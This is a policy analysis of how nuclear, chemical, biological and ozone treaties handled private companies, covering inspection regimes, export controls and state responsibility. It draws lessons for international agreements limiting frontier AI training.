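A small discrepancy between a plant's records and its measured stock is normal because measurements are imperfect. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 2,000 and ships 1,900. Its records should show 600 kilograms. If the measured stock is 597, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. With a measurement error of 0.1 percent of the plutonium received, or 2 kilograms, the gap is not very alarming. But a plant that receives 8,000 kilograms would have an error of 8 kilograms at the same accuracy, and the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb.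 Large plants therefore also need seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved the material.

Inspectors then test the figures. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They choose some containers to check at random, so that a state can't safely tamper with any. If material is missing from 8 of 100 containers, an inspector who carefully measures a random 25 of the 100 has about a 91 percent chance of including at least one of the eight. The agency aims for a detection rate of at least 90 percent for the most sensitive material.

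The template also limits inspections. The yearly limit for each country includes 50 inspector-days for each reactor. The agency normally announces routine visits between a day and a week ahead, though it may make some without warning.

The agency asks the state to explain any discrepancy in the figures. Its governing board can report a country to the United Nations Security Council if the agency can't verify that no material has gone missing. The board doesn't need to prove that anyone diverted it, or decide whether the government or a company was at fault. This partly avoids the difficulty that Putnam identified, since a government can't escape a report by blaming its industry. In practice, according to Baker, the agency seems to reserve such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. The treaty itself sets no penalty.

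Private ownership can make the accounting for nuclear material a little more reliable. The agency considers how independent plant operators are of the state's accounting system when it decides how much to inspect. If a company and a government office keep separate figures, anyone who diverts material has to falsify both. The agency also compares each plant's reported shipments with the next plant's reported receipts, and a company that pays for its fuel has its own reason to measure it. This supports the view that private development can make promises easier to check, if the companies and the state do not collude.

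### Fear for trade secrets, and the American offer of 1967

West German companies competed with American and British ones for reactor orders. Under the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty, foreign inspectors, possibly including some from the Soviet bloc, would enter West German plants but not plants in countries that already had the bomb. West German industry feared that inspectors would steal its designs and that delays and paperwork would raise its costs. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, called the treaty the Morgenthau Plan squared, after a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

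Other countries tried to protect the parts of the industry where they were strong. Baker reports that Japan wanted especially strict rules against disclosure, and the main producers of uranium and thorium opposed safeguards on mining. The producers got their way, and the template exempts mines and ore processing.

In December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the agency inspect all American nuclear plants except those with direct significance for national security. Britain soon made a similar offer. Inspections of American power stations could reveal very little about whether the United States was making bombs, which the treaty would allow it to do. The offer was useful because it placed American companies under the same burden as their foreign competitors. Baker reports that this was apparently critical in easing the fear of commercial disadvantage, and that the nuclear-armed states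 volunteered their commercial plants again in the 1990s, when the agency wanted wider powers.

The offer committed the United States to less than it seemed to at the time. The agreement implementing it did not enter into force until 1980, and the agency has inspected only a small share of the eligible plants. But the offer shows that a government can make inspections more acceptable to foreign companies by accepting some itself, even if those have almost no value as verification.

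The template protects companies in several ways. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must take every precaution to protect commercial secrets. If a state considers a design especially sensitive, inspectors examine it on the state's premises and do not take a copy away. States can object to individual inspectors and send escorts with the ones they accept. A state can also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step in a process. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves that area, without needing to learn how the process works.

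These protections seem to have worked. Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure since 1970, and no complaint of one from any government under safeguards. The agency was assessing its own record, and a successful theft might never be discovered. But states were satisfied enough to let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs, which suggests that commercial secrecy alone need not prevent a deal.

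Limits on access also weakened the system. Routine inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" in a plant. West German researchers had promoted this approach because it relied on instruments and kept inspectors from wandering around. It suited the companies but did little to help the agency find undeclared plants.

### When exporters competed

The treaty also requires its members to insist on safeguards when they sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons. This promise restrained companies more directly, because they could lose sales over it.

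Doubts about such sales grew in May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Both governments had provided the reactor and heavy water as official aid, so private companies were not to blame. In 1975 seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common export rules, and these meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

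In June 1975, while the talks were going on, West Germany and Brazil signed the largest nuclear export deal yet made. Kraftwerk Union, a subsidiary of Siemens and AEG, was to supply up to eight reactors. Brazil would also get technology for enriching uranium and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both processes can produce material for bombs, and Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

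The American company Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first reactor, but the US government would not let it offer enrichment or reprocessing technology. The United States restrained its own company, but a foreign competitor took the order. A government faces the same problem if it restricts AI companies at home while laboratories abroad remain unrestricted.

West Germany had ratified the treaty only weeks earlier, and the sale did not break it, because Brazil agreed to safeguards on everything it received. The government in Bonn knew about the sale and supported it, partly because Kraftwerk Union needed foreign orders. It kept to the contract despite pressure from President Carter, but announced in 1977 that it would approve no further exports of reprocessing plants. By 2000 the deal had produced only one working reactor, and Brazil's armed forces had pursued enrichment separately,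 outside safeguards. A private company's interests shaped what its government wanted, so the government's commitment could look weaker even while it kept control of the company.

In 1978 the suppliers published their guidelines, in which they agreed to require safeguards on the nuclear items they exported and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export licences. Suppliers could still compete on any conditions the guidelines did not set. Canada had decided after the Indian test to sell reactors only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In 1979 Argentina rejected a cheaper bid from Canada's state-owned exporter and bought from Kraftwerk Union, whose government set less strict conditions. The suppliers as a group did not adopt Canada's condition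 until 1992.

It is unclear how much private ownership contributed to this. Canada's state-owned exporter also wanted the Argentine order, but the Canadian government was willing to lose the order. The two governments' attitudes explain the difference at least as well as the ownership of the exporters does.

### The private suppliers of the Khan network

A contractor's employee, not an inspector, committed the best-known theft of enrichment secrets. In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering company that served Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment consortium. Urenco enriches uranium in centrifuges, cylinders that spin very fast to separate heavier atoms from lighter ones. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of who supplied the parts. Pakistan then bought from companies in the Netherlands, Switzerland,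 West Germany and Britain.

Much of this trade was legal at first, because export lists covered complete centrifuges but left out many of their components. In 1978 a British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric sold Pakistan inverters, devices that control the speed of a centrifuge's motor. A member of parliament raised the sale publicly, by some accounts after a tip from a German businessman whom the buyers had cut out of the deal. Britain then restricted exports of inverters, but one batch had already left.

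From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to other countries, including Iran and Libya. It ordered parts from a factory in Malaysia whose owners said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship carrying some of these parts to Libya diverted to Italy, and Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had worked at the factory, later said he had tipped off the Americans.

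The A.Q. Khan network is the nearest example in the nuclear record to widespread involuntary defection by private companies. Governments in Europe and Malaysia had promised not to help other countries build bombs, and companies on their territory helped anyway. Some of these governments could have done more to prevent it, but were slow to widen their export lists or prosecute offenders. Private suppliers made the network possible, but their orders, shipments and disgruntled partners also gave investigators leads.

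Khan himself ran a state laboratory. Pakistan's government said he had sold the technology without its permission, but many foreign observers have doubted this. Governments can therefore blame a breach on their own employees as well as on private companies.

### The sites that inspectors missed

Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, the kind based on INFCIRC/153. This record spans half a century and dozens of countries, many of them with private nuclear companies, but it covers only the plants that states had declared.

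Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while they were under comprehensive safeguards, and inspectors did not find them. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to ones inspectors visited. The world learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, and the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded four years later that it had very likely been a nuclear reactor.

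Specialists cited by Baker give several reasons why the system's designers did little to detect secret plants. Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find such plants, thought most countries could not build the whole chain of facilities by themselves, and considered wide inspection powers politically unacceptable. They also lacked good technical methods for the search. In theory the IAEA could demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it rarely did, because this amounted to an accusation.

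Even weak safeguards could catch a careless liar, because inspectors could compare a false declaration with other evidence. When North Korea declared its material in the early 1990s, the first inspections showed that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Syria said it had bought barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation, for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers gave its purpose as acid filtration.

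After Iraq, the IAEA accepted that verification had to cover undeclared material and activities as well. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that states can add to the first. States that accept it must report on some places that hold no nuclear material, including factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. This extended verification to private companies outside the nuclear industry proper, which worried governments. During the negotiations India pointed out that collecting the information from industry would be difficult, and other states objected that they would need new laws or that their constitutions might not allow the searches.

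Baker considers the stronger system largely successful but says it is nearly untested against secret weapons work. In Iran, inspectors using their wider powers found man-made uranium particles at three suspect sites, and the government struggled to explain their presence. The agency still relies heavily on national intelligence services for tips about where to look. At the end of 2021, it had not finished assessing whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared material or activities.

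The programmes that escaped detection belonged to governments, not to private companies that had defied them. This fits the view that the will of governments matters more than ownership. It also gives some support to the view that private development helps, because a state programme can hide behind military secrecy. But the good behaviour of private nuclear plants is only weak evidence about how AI companies would behave. A power company has almost nothing to gain by diverting plutonium that it can't lawfully sell, whereas an AI company that secretly trained a forbidden model could profit from using it.

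### Whether the comparison with AI holds

AI may be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because fewer companies are involved. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Training the largest models also takes enormous data centres, and he thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies. He thinks that by 2030 a single training run could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, which he compares to the demand of a city of a million people.

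Belfield proposes using access to chips as the incentive to cooperate. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of its AI companies, and countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. He says his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for concentrated computing power.

His figures are good evidence that a few governments could restrict the supply of chips, but weaker evidence about whether a government can keep its own promise, because they count the companies that make equipment and a promise to limit training depends on the companies that use it. Many of the key suppliers are outside the United States and China. Dutch or Taiwanese controls might stop a Chinese company from breaking a limit, but they wouldn't make Beijing more willing to enforce it.

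*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear technology on three grounds. Nuclear technology has a few uses, while AI has uses in almost every industry. AI has no ingredient as controllable as the plutonium or enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, which suppliers can withhold. Even one old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

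The argument about ingredients is the most contested. AI Frontiers acknowledges that Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But it cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and expects Chinese companies to catch up in time. More efficient algorithms could also reduce the need for the best chips. Baker, who did his research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, counts the concentrated supply of chips as an advantage over uranium, whose sources and processing plants are more scattered. The two largely agree about today's supply chain and mostly dispute how long it will last and how much it matters. Smuggling alone doesn't settle the dispute, since the Khan network also evaded export controls without making them useless.

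AI becomes more valuable gradually, which creates a different problem for a treaty. The IAEA can say roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, but nobody can name a comparable amount of computing power at which a model becomes dangerous. Belfield explains that regulators use a threshold of 10^26 operations as a proxy because they often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained. As algorithms improve, a company could stay below the threshold and still build something the treaty was meant to prevent.

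AI Frontiers argues for relying instead on standards bodies and existing regulators, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Its argument is strongest against attempts to stop AI from spreading around the world. An agreement between two leading countries to limit their largest training runs has a narrower aim, and could still work even if older models spread.

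Baker expresses "qualified optimism" about checking such limits. He argues that inspectors could adapt nuclear accounting to count chips, but only if engineers first develop secure ways to check what the chips are doing without exposing private data. Nuclear inspectors have never had to verify how anyone used software.

| | Nuclear technology | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | Governments own the weapons. State and private companies share the civilian industry. | Mostly private companies. |
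| **Number of suppliers** | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each listed dual-use good (Belfield). | 1 to 3 companies at many steps of the supply chain (Belfield). |
| **Physical trace** | Radiation, and particles from enrichment that inspectors can collect (Baker). | Large data centres and heavy use of power, but nothing comparable to those particles. |
| **Ease of copying** | People can copy designs, but every bomb needs its own fissile material. | Anyone who has a trained model's files can copy them at almost no cost. |
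| **Civilian value** | Mainly electricity, with less than 10 percent of the world's energy (AI Frontiers). | Uses across most of the economy. |
| **Source of funds** | State budgets for weapons, and utilities, their customers and governments for power plants. | Mostly investors and the companies' own revenue. |

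## Treaties that reached into private industry

Nuclear inspectors deal with a small industry whose companies have little to gain by diverting plutonium. Later negotiators faced much larger private industries, and some treaties threatened companies' profitable products. American chemical manufacturers supported inspections of their own plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but American drug companies objected to a similar plan for biological weapons. The United States rejected that plan in 2001. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, companies had to cut production of gases that damaged the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted at first but later gave its support.

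### Why the chemical industry backed a ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Nearly all the ingredients for these weapons have ordinary uses, so governments couldn't ban them outright. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, but one chemical step turns it into mustard gas.

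Private companies had already embarrassed their governments over such chemicals. In the 1980s the West German company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a poison-gas factory at Rabta. The West German government at first dismissed American accusations, then conceded in early 1989 that they were right. Because its own intelligence service had passed on warnings years earlier, outsiders could reasonably wonder whether the government had been unable to stop the company or had not tried.

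American chemical companies once lobbied against ratifying the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, traces their change of mind to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced them that military work could badly damage their reputation.

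The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of the country's chemical capacity, began supporting a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made these weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. The association also expected a better treaty if it helped write one, and it knew that opposing the ban would look bad.

In 1990 Occidental Chemical and Mobay refused to sell the US Army thionyl chloride, which it needed for new nerve-gas shells. The government tried to make Occidental sell, then gave up. That May President Bush offered to stop producing the weapons, partly for diplomatic reasons. The episode somewhat supports the view that private ownership can reinforce restraint, but the government could probably have found the chemical elsewhere if it had wanted it badly enough.

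Trade gave the industry another reason to want the United States to join the treaty. Members may not sell the most dangerous chemicals to non-members, and three years after the treaty took effect this ban widened to a second class that includes thiodiglycol. A White House fact sheet, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists as *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, cites the association's estimate that staying out could put $600 million a year in American sales at risk. That was only about 1 percent of the industry's exports, which the association's president, Fred Webber, put at over $60 billion. By 1997 the association had also supported a ban on chemical weapons for nearly 20 years, so the trade limits explain its urgency that year better than its original decision to support a ban.

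Opponents of the treaty doubted that the association spoke for every affected company. At a hearing in April 1997, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Senator Jesse Helms said that the association represented 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He quoted former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who had argued that big companies cope easily with regulation and that it keeps smaller competitors out of the market. The White House replied that the treaty would affect about 2,000 companies and that 1,800 of them would only have to tick a box on a form.

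Rumsfeld had a point, since the Office of Technology Assessment also expected the paperwork to burden small firms more, and many of them had never heard of the treaty. When the government invited 2,400 companies to seminars about it in 1993, only 110 took part. The support that made the treaty possible came mostly from large companies, which could afford to comply.

### How inspectors check a chemical plant

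Each government is responsible for every chemical plant on its territory, including foreign-owned ones. It must pass a law requiring companies to report, and then send their figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Under the timetable in the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, figures for the past year are due within 90 days of the year's end. Plans for the more dangerous chemicals are due before the start of the year they cover.

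The treaty sorts chemicals into classes by how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains the weapons themselves, such as sarin, and ingredients one step away from them. A country may keep no more than a tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medicine and research into protection against chemical weapons. Most of the commercial industry works with chemicals in the other classes.

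| | Companies declare from | Inspections start from | Notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 2** (some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol) | 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| **Schedule 3** (heavy commercial use, such as phosgene) | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| **Other organic chemicals** | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

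Inspectors check that a plant isn't making weapons, that its chemical quantities match its declared business and that nobody is diverting chemicals to another site. They examine the equipment and records and may take samples. A careful producer of nerve agents would use corrosion-resistant vessels, but the Office of Technology Assessment warned that a reckless government could use ordinary ones and replace them as they corroded, so equipment alone can mislead inspectors. Samples from walls or floors can reveal traces of a banned chemical, unless the violator has cleaned up well or made a closely related pesticide in the same vessels.

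The treaty also limits routine inspections to two a year at any site. For the last two classes in the table, a country's yearly total can't exceed 20, or three plus 5 percent of its declared sites, whichever is lower. A country with 100 sites would receive at most eight visits. According to figures from the 1997 hearing, the United States had roughly 1,900 sites in these classes, so its limit was 20, and an average site could expect a visit about once every 95 years.

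Inspections of industry started slowly. In *Still Rudderless*, a review of the treaty's first two years, Smithson counted 120 inspections at commercial plants by mid-June 1999. The yearly number later reached 241 but fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a statement to the members' annual conference, India (2025) said that the OPCW planned only 210 inspections for 2026 and urged it to carry out the 241 budgeted for 2027.

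A visit every 95 years would not deter a company that could make a lot of money by cheating. That rate may be enough for the chemical industry because nerve gas has no lawful market, and few companies would risk their whole business for a secret order. The inspections mainly make it harder for a government to use a declared plant as cover. A limit on AI training would need much more frequent checks.

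A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the other country may not refuse it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). No member is known to have requested one, perhaps because the request amounts to an accusation.

### Trade secrets and military secrets

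Companies tried the inspections before they had to accept them. *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989), a *New York Times* report, describes a three-day trial that February at a plant in West Virginia. The plant's owner, Akzo, had volunteered, and officials from the US arms control agency played the inspectors under an agreement with the manufacturers' association. The Soviet Union, Brazil, Sweden, Hungary and Italy had also held trials. The trials tested the procedures and got companies used to inspectors.

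The resulting rules let companies hide a lot from inspectors. For most Schedule 2 plants, the OPCW and the government negotiate an agreement, with the owner's help, on where inspectors may go and what they may sample. The agreement can exclude research laboratories. A company that uses a secret catalyst can provide samples of the raw materials and final products but withhold the mixture that contains the catalyst. Staff can also cover sensitive equipment. If inspectors remain suspicious, the company has to satisfy them in another way, such as by showing them more records.

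These protections didn't satisfy everyone. Kathleen Bailey's testimony to the Senate illustrates the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described a mock inspection at a factory that made rocket propellant. Analysts used a few samples to work out the propellant's classified ingredients and much of its classified production process. Her laboratory also found that the testing instrument still revealed traces after technicians had cleaned it.

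Government secrets caused more trouble than company secrets. In June 1991 American chemical manufacturers and their foreign counterparts asked negotiators to extend inspections to all plants capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. Most plants making the listed chemicals were in Western countries, so a wider system would spread the burden to competitors elsewhere. The US government liked the idea at first, but negotiated a narrower rule after realising that inspectors would gain access to sensitive military sites that held controlled chemicals. Some developing countries also wanted fewer inspections, to protect their young chemical industries.

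Congress weakened the system further when it wrote the treaty into American law in 1998. The law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. It also exempts many mixtures from declaration if they contain less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical, although industry and foreign officials had informally agreed on 30 percent. Smithson insists that the chemical industry did not ask for these exemptions. Two other countries soon told the head of the OPCW that they would copy the ban on sending samples abroad.

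The United States was also years late in declaring its commercial plants, because Congress and government departments were slow to pass the law and divide up the work. Italy, China, France and Germany threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until it declared them. Putnam might have called this involuntary defection, since the president had wanted the treaty. Legislators and officials caused the breach, not the companies, which were asking for the treaty to go ahead.

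The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 members, and they have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. The most serious violator was the Syrian government, which joined in 2013, kept part of its programme hidden and went on using chemical weapons in its civil war.

### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to create some, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman had produced a complete draft. Under the draft, countries would declare their defence programmes, their most secure laboratories and some of their production plants, including vaccine factories. Inspectors would visit a random selection of these sites at two weeks' notice, though the host could decide how much they saw. A country could also ask for an investigation of a suspicious site.

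The American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, objected most strongly to the random visits. A company may spend years developing a microbe that produces a drug, and a visitor who stole a few cells could grow more. Companies also feared that a visit would start rumours that they made germ weapons. PhRMA would accept investigations of specific suspicions, as long as other countries first voted to allow them.

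PhRMA and the biotechnology industry's association had both supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, as the White House fact sheet records, so PhRMA was not against arms control in general. The drug companies had no germ weapons business to protect either, but they thought the new visits threatened their most valuable secrets. They also had less to fear from failure than the chemical companies, because they would lose no exports if the protocol collapsed and the public was not blaming them for germ warfare.

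On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told negotiators that the United States would not accept the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and that no changes to the text would make it acceptable. He argued that the protocol would not help detect cheating and would do little to deter it. He also said it would put company secrets and the government's own defence research at risk, and might weaken controls on exports of biological equipment. Wasil and colleagues attribute the American rejection to concern for proprietary information, but that was only one of Mahley's objections.

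The doubts about detection had a sound technical basis. A chemical weapons programme needs tonnes of material, and inspectors can compare what enters a plant with what leaves it. But bacteria multiply, so a country could keep a small vial and later grow a weapon in the same tanks a vaccine maker uses. It could clean those tanks during the two weeks before a visit. Even finding anthrax might prove little, because it occurs naturally in soil. Supporters of the protocol agreed that visits would miss some cheating, but thought that having to declare and explain sites would make cheating harder.

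The US government also had secrets. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that one agency had built copies of a Soviet germ bomb and that another had assembled a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy. Officials called both projects defensive, but foreign governments might well have disagreed if inspectors had found them.

The drug industry was probably not the deciding factor in Washington's rejection of the protocol in July 2001. Britain and Switzerland also have large drug companies, and both wanted the protocol. The Bush administration was hostile to several other treaties that year, including some that did not concern drug companies. But the industry may have mattered more earlier. For years American negotiators had pressed for fewer and less intrusive visits, partly to satisfy the companies and partly to protect defence laboratories. They thus helped produce the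 weak inspections that Washington then gave as a reason for rejecting the whole text.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards expanded its germ weapons programme. Part of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that the state presented as civilian. Biopreparat employed many thousands of people and also made real vaccines and medicines. Smithson describes it as a mask for the weapons programme and points out that Iraq later disguised germ weapons plants as commercial ones.

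Outsiders had some evidence of cheating from 1979, when anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk. The US government blamed a leak from a secret weapons plant, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and few other governments challenged that story. Western governments did not learn how large Biopreparat's programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had broken the convention.

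The Soviet government had no private company to blame. It owned every laboratory, appointed every director and could have ended the programme with an order. Putnam would call this voluntary defection. The case is strong evidence that state control alone does not make a promise credible, but it doesn't show that governments break promises more often than companies do. The Soviet government would still have wanted the weapons if private firms had owned the laboratories.

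Biopreparat also complicates the argument that private development makes cheating easier to expose because employees talk, since employees of this state programme talked too. But it took about 15 years, and Pasechnik had to leave his country to do it. An employee of an American or European company could have gone to a newspaper at much less risk.

Inspectors can't assume that a site is private because its owner has a civilian name. They need to know who pays for the work and who gives the orders, which is often harder to find out than who holds the shares. The same difficulty would arise with an AI laboratory that was nominally private but worked mainly for its government.

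### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and put the bubbles in plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the warning but promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

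The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes but largely stopped around 1981, when further regulation seemed unlikely. The chemicals it had found would cost several times as much as CFCs, and customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal.

In September 1986 DuPont announced it would support an international limit on CFCs. British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica the year before, but DuPont also had commercial reasons. American environmentalists had gone to court to force the government to regulate CFCs, so companies expected new rules at home. If only the United States acted, European producers could take DuPont's customers. DuPont also said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

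Some European companies suspected that DuPont already had a substitute for CFCs and was using the treaty to beat them. DuPont may have expected its research to give it an advantage, but it still faced years of costly development. Fear of rules that applied only to American companies seems to explain its timing better, though the two motives are hard to separate. CFCs provided only around 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, which made the risk easier to take.

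In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by 1999, and developing countries got ten more years. DuPont still opposed a complete ban. On 4 March 1988 its chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the populated northern latitudes, and nine days later DuPont said it would phase out CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000, and they later brought the date forward to 1996.

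The protocol also took away much of the advantage of staying outside. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and buying their refrigerators and other products that contained the gases. Suppose a country earned $100 million a year by exporting refrigerators, and making them without CFCs would add $10 million a year to its costs. If the countries that bought half of those exports joined the protocol, it would save $10 million a year by staying out but lose $50 million in sales. Each new member made staying out more expensive. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992.

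Limits on CFC production could even be profitable for a while. The US government gave each of the five American producers a quota based on its past output, and scarcity then pushed up the price. Producers could earn more on the CFCs they still sold while they built factories for the replacements. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover this windfall.

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors who enter factories. Governments report how much of the banned or restricted gases their companies make, import and export, and scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 US government scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced around half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found private foam makers using the gas because it was cheap. The Chinese government closed illegal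 producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

This is a clearer case of involuntary defection by private companies than any under the chemical or biological treaties. China had promised to stop producing the gas and had little reason to resume, but small factories broke the rule for several years. Other countries detected the violations from outside China, and the Chinese government then enforced the rule, so the agreement survived.

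### When companies have accepted binding rules

Companies were more willing to support a binding rule when they expected something worse without one. Without a treaty, chemical manufacturers faced lost exports and a damaged reputation, and DuPont faced American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors. Drug companies, by contrast, could keep their business unchanged if the biological weapons protocol failed.

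Being able to stay in business also mattered, but it was not enough to win companies' support. None of the drug companies needed to sell germ weapons, but they still objected because they thought the inspections themselves would be expensive. The ozone treaty restricted DuPont's products much more but intruded much less on its privacy. A company may need a very strong reason to give up both a product and its secrets.

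Each industry also wanted its competitors to carry the same burden. Chemical manufacturers asked for wider inspections partly for this reason, and the Montreal Protocol's trade rules helped extend the burden to competing CFC producers. Helping to write the rules was useful to the chemical companies, but taking part doesn't guarantee that an industry will support a treaty. Drug companies also spent years advising negotiators, and they used much of that influence to resist site visits.

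Frontier AI developers would meet only some of these conditions. Governments could withhold advanced chips from countries outside an agreement, as Belfield proposes, which would work like the trade limits in the chemical and ozone treaties. But a cap on training would restrict the developers' main product, and they have no substitute ready that would earn as much. Their secrets are also more like a drug company's than a chemical plant's, because a thief who copies a model's files has the whole product. Companies might accept a duty to test models before release more readily than a cap, because testing would threaten sales less.

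Three cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because they differ in too many ways. Two concern weapons and one concerns pollution, chemicals are easier to count than bacteria, and different presidents made the final decisions. The cases also overlap, since DuPont belonged to the association that supported the chemical treaty. Most of the evidence about companies' motives comes from the United States.

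Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and that this is why states have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones. Companies hardly matter in this explanation. It explains well why governments were willing to give up poison gas, but not why the chemical ban acquired inspectors and the biological one did not, since governments had renounced both kinds of weapon.

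Industry support may also result partly from government determination. DuPont changed its position when it expected regulation, and the chemical manufacturers joined the talks because they thought a treaty was coming with or without them. If companies support rules mainly when they expect their governments to impose them anyway, their support gives a foreign rival some evidence of the government's intentions, but it can't substitute for the government's own resolve.

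## What powers states have over their AI firms

To keep a promise about AI, a government needs power over the companies that could break it. Each country's own law determines what its officials can make a company do. Other governments will also want to know whether the state is responsible for a breach it did not order, which is a matter of international law.

### When a state answers for a private company

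States are not normally responsible for what private companies do. The exceptions are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles' rules of attribution determine when a private act counts as an act of the state. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as binding custom.

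Article 5 applies to a company while it exercises governmental authority that the law gives it, for example by running a prison. An AI company that trains a model for ordinary customers is not exercising such authority, however powerful the model is.

Under Article 8, a state is responsible for a company's conduct if the company acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. This test is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, armed and trained the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not attribute the rebels' abuses to it, because nobody had shown that the United States controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. Owning a company isn't enough either, unless the state uses its ownership to bring about the act. A government that ordered a laboratory to train a forbidden model would be responsible for the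 breach, but it probably would not be if the laboratory trained the model on its own initiative, using chips the government had subsidised.

Article 11 applies when a state acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, apparently without orders. The court held Iran responsible for the occupation from when its leaders endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages. Congratulating a company on a forbidden model would probably not amount to adoption, but protecting the project and taking it over might.

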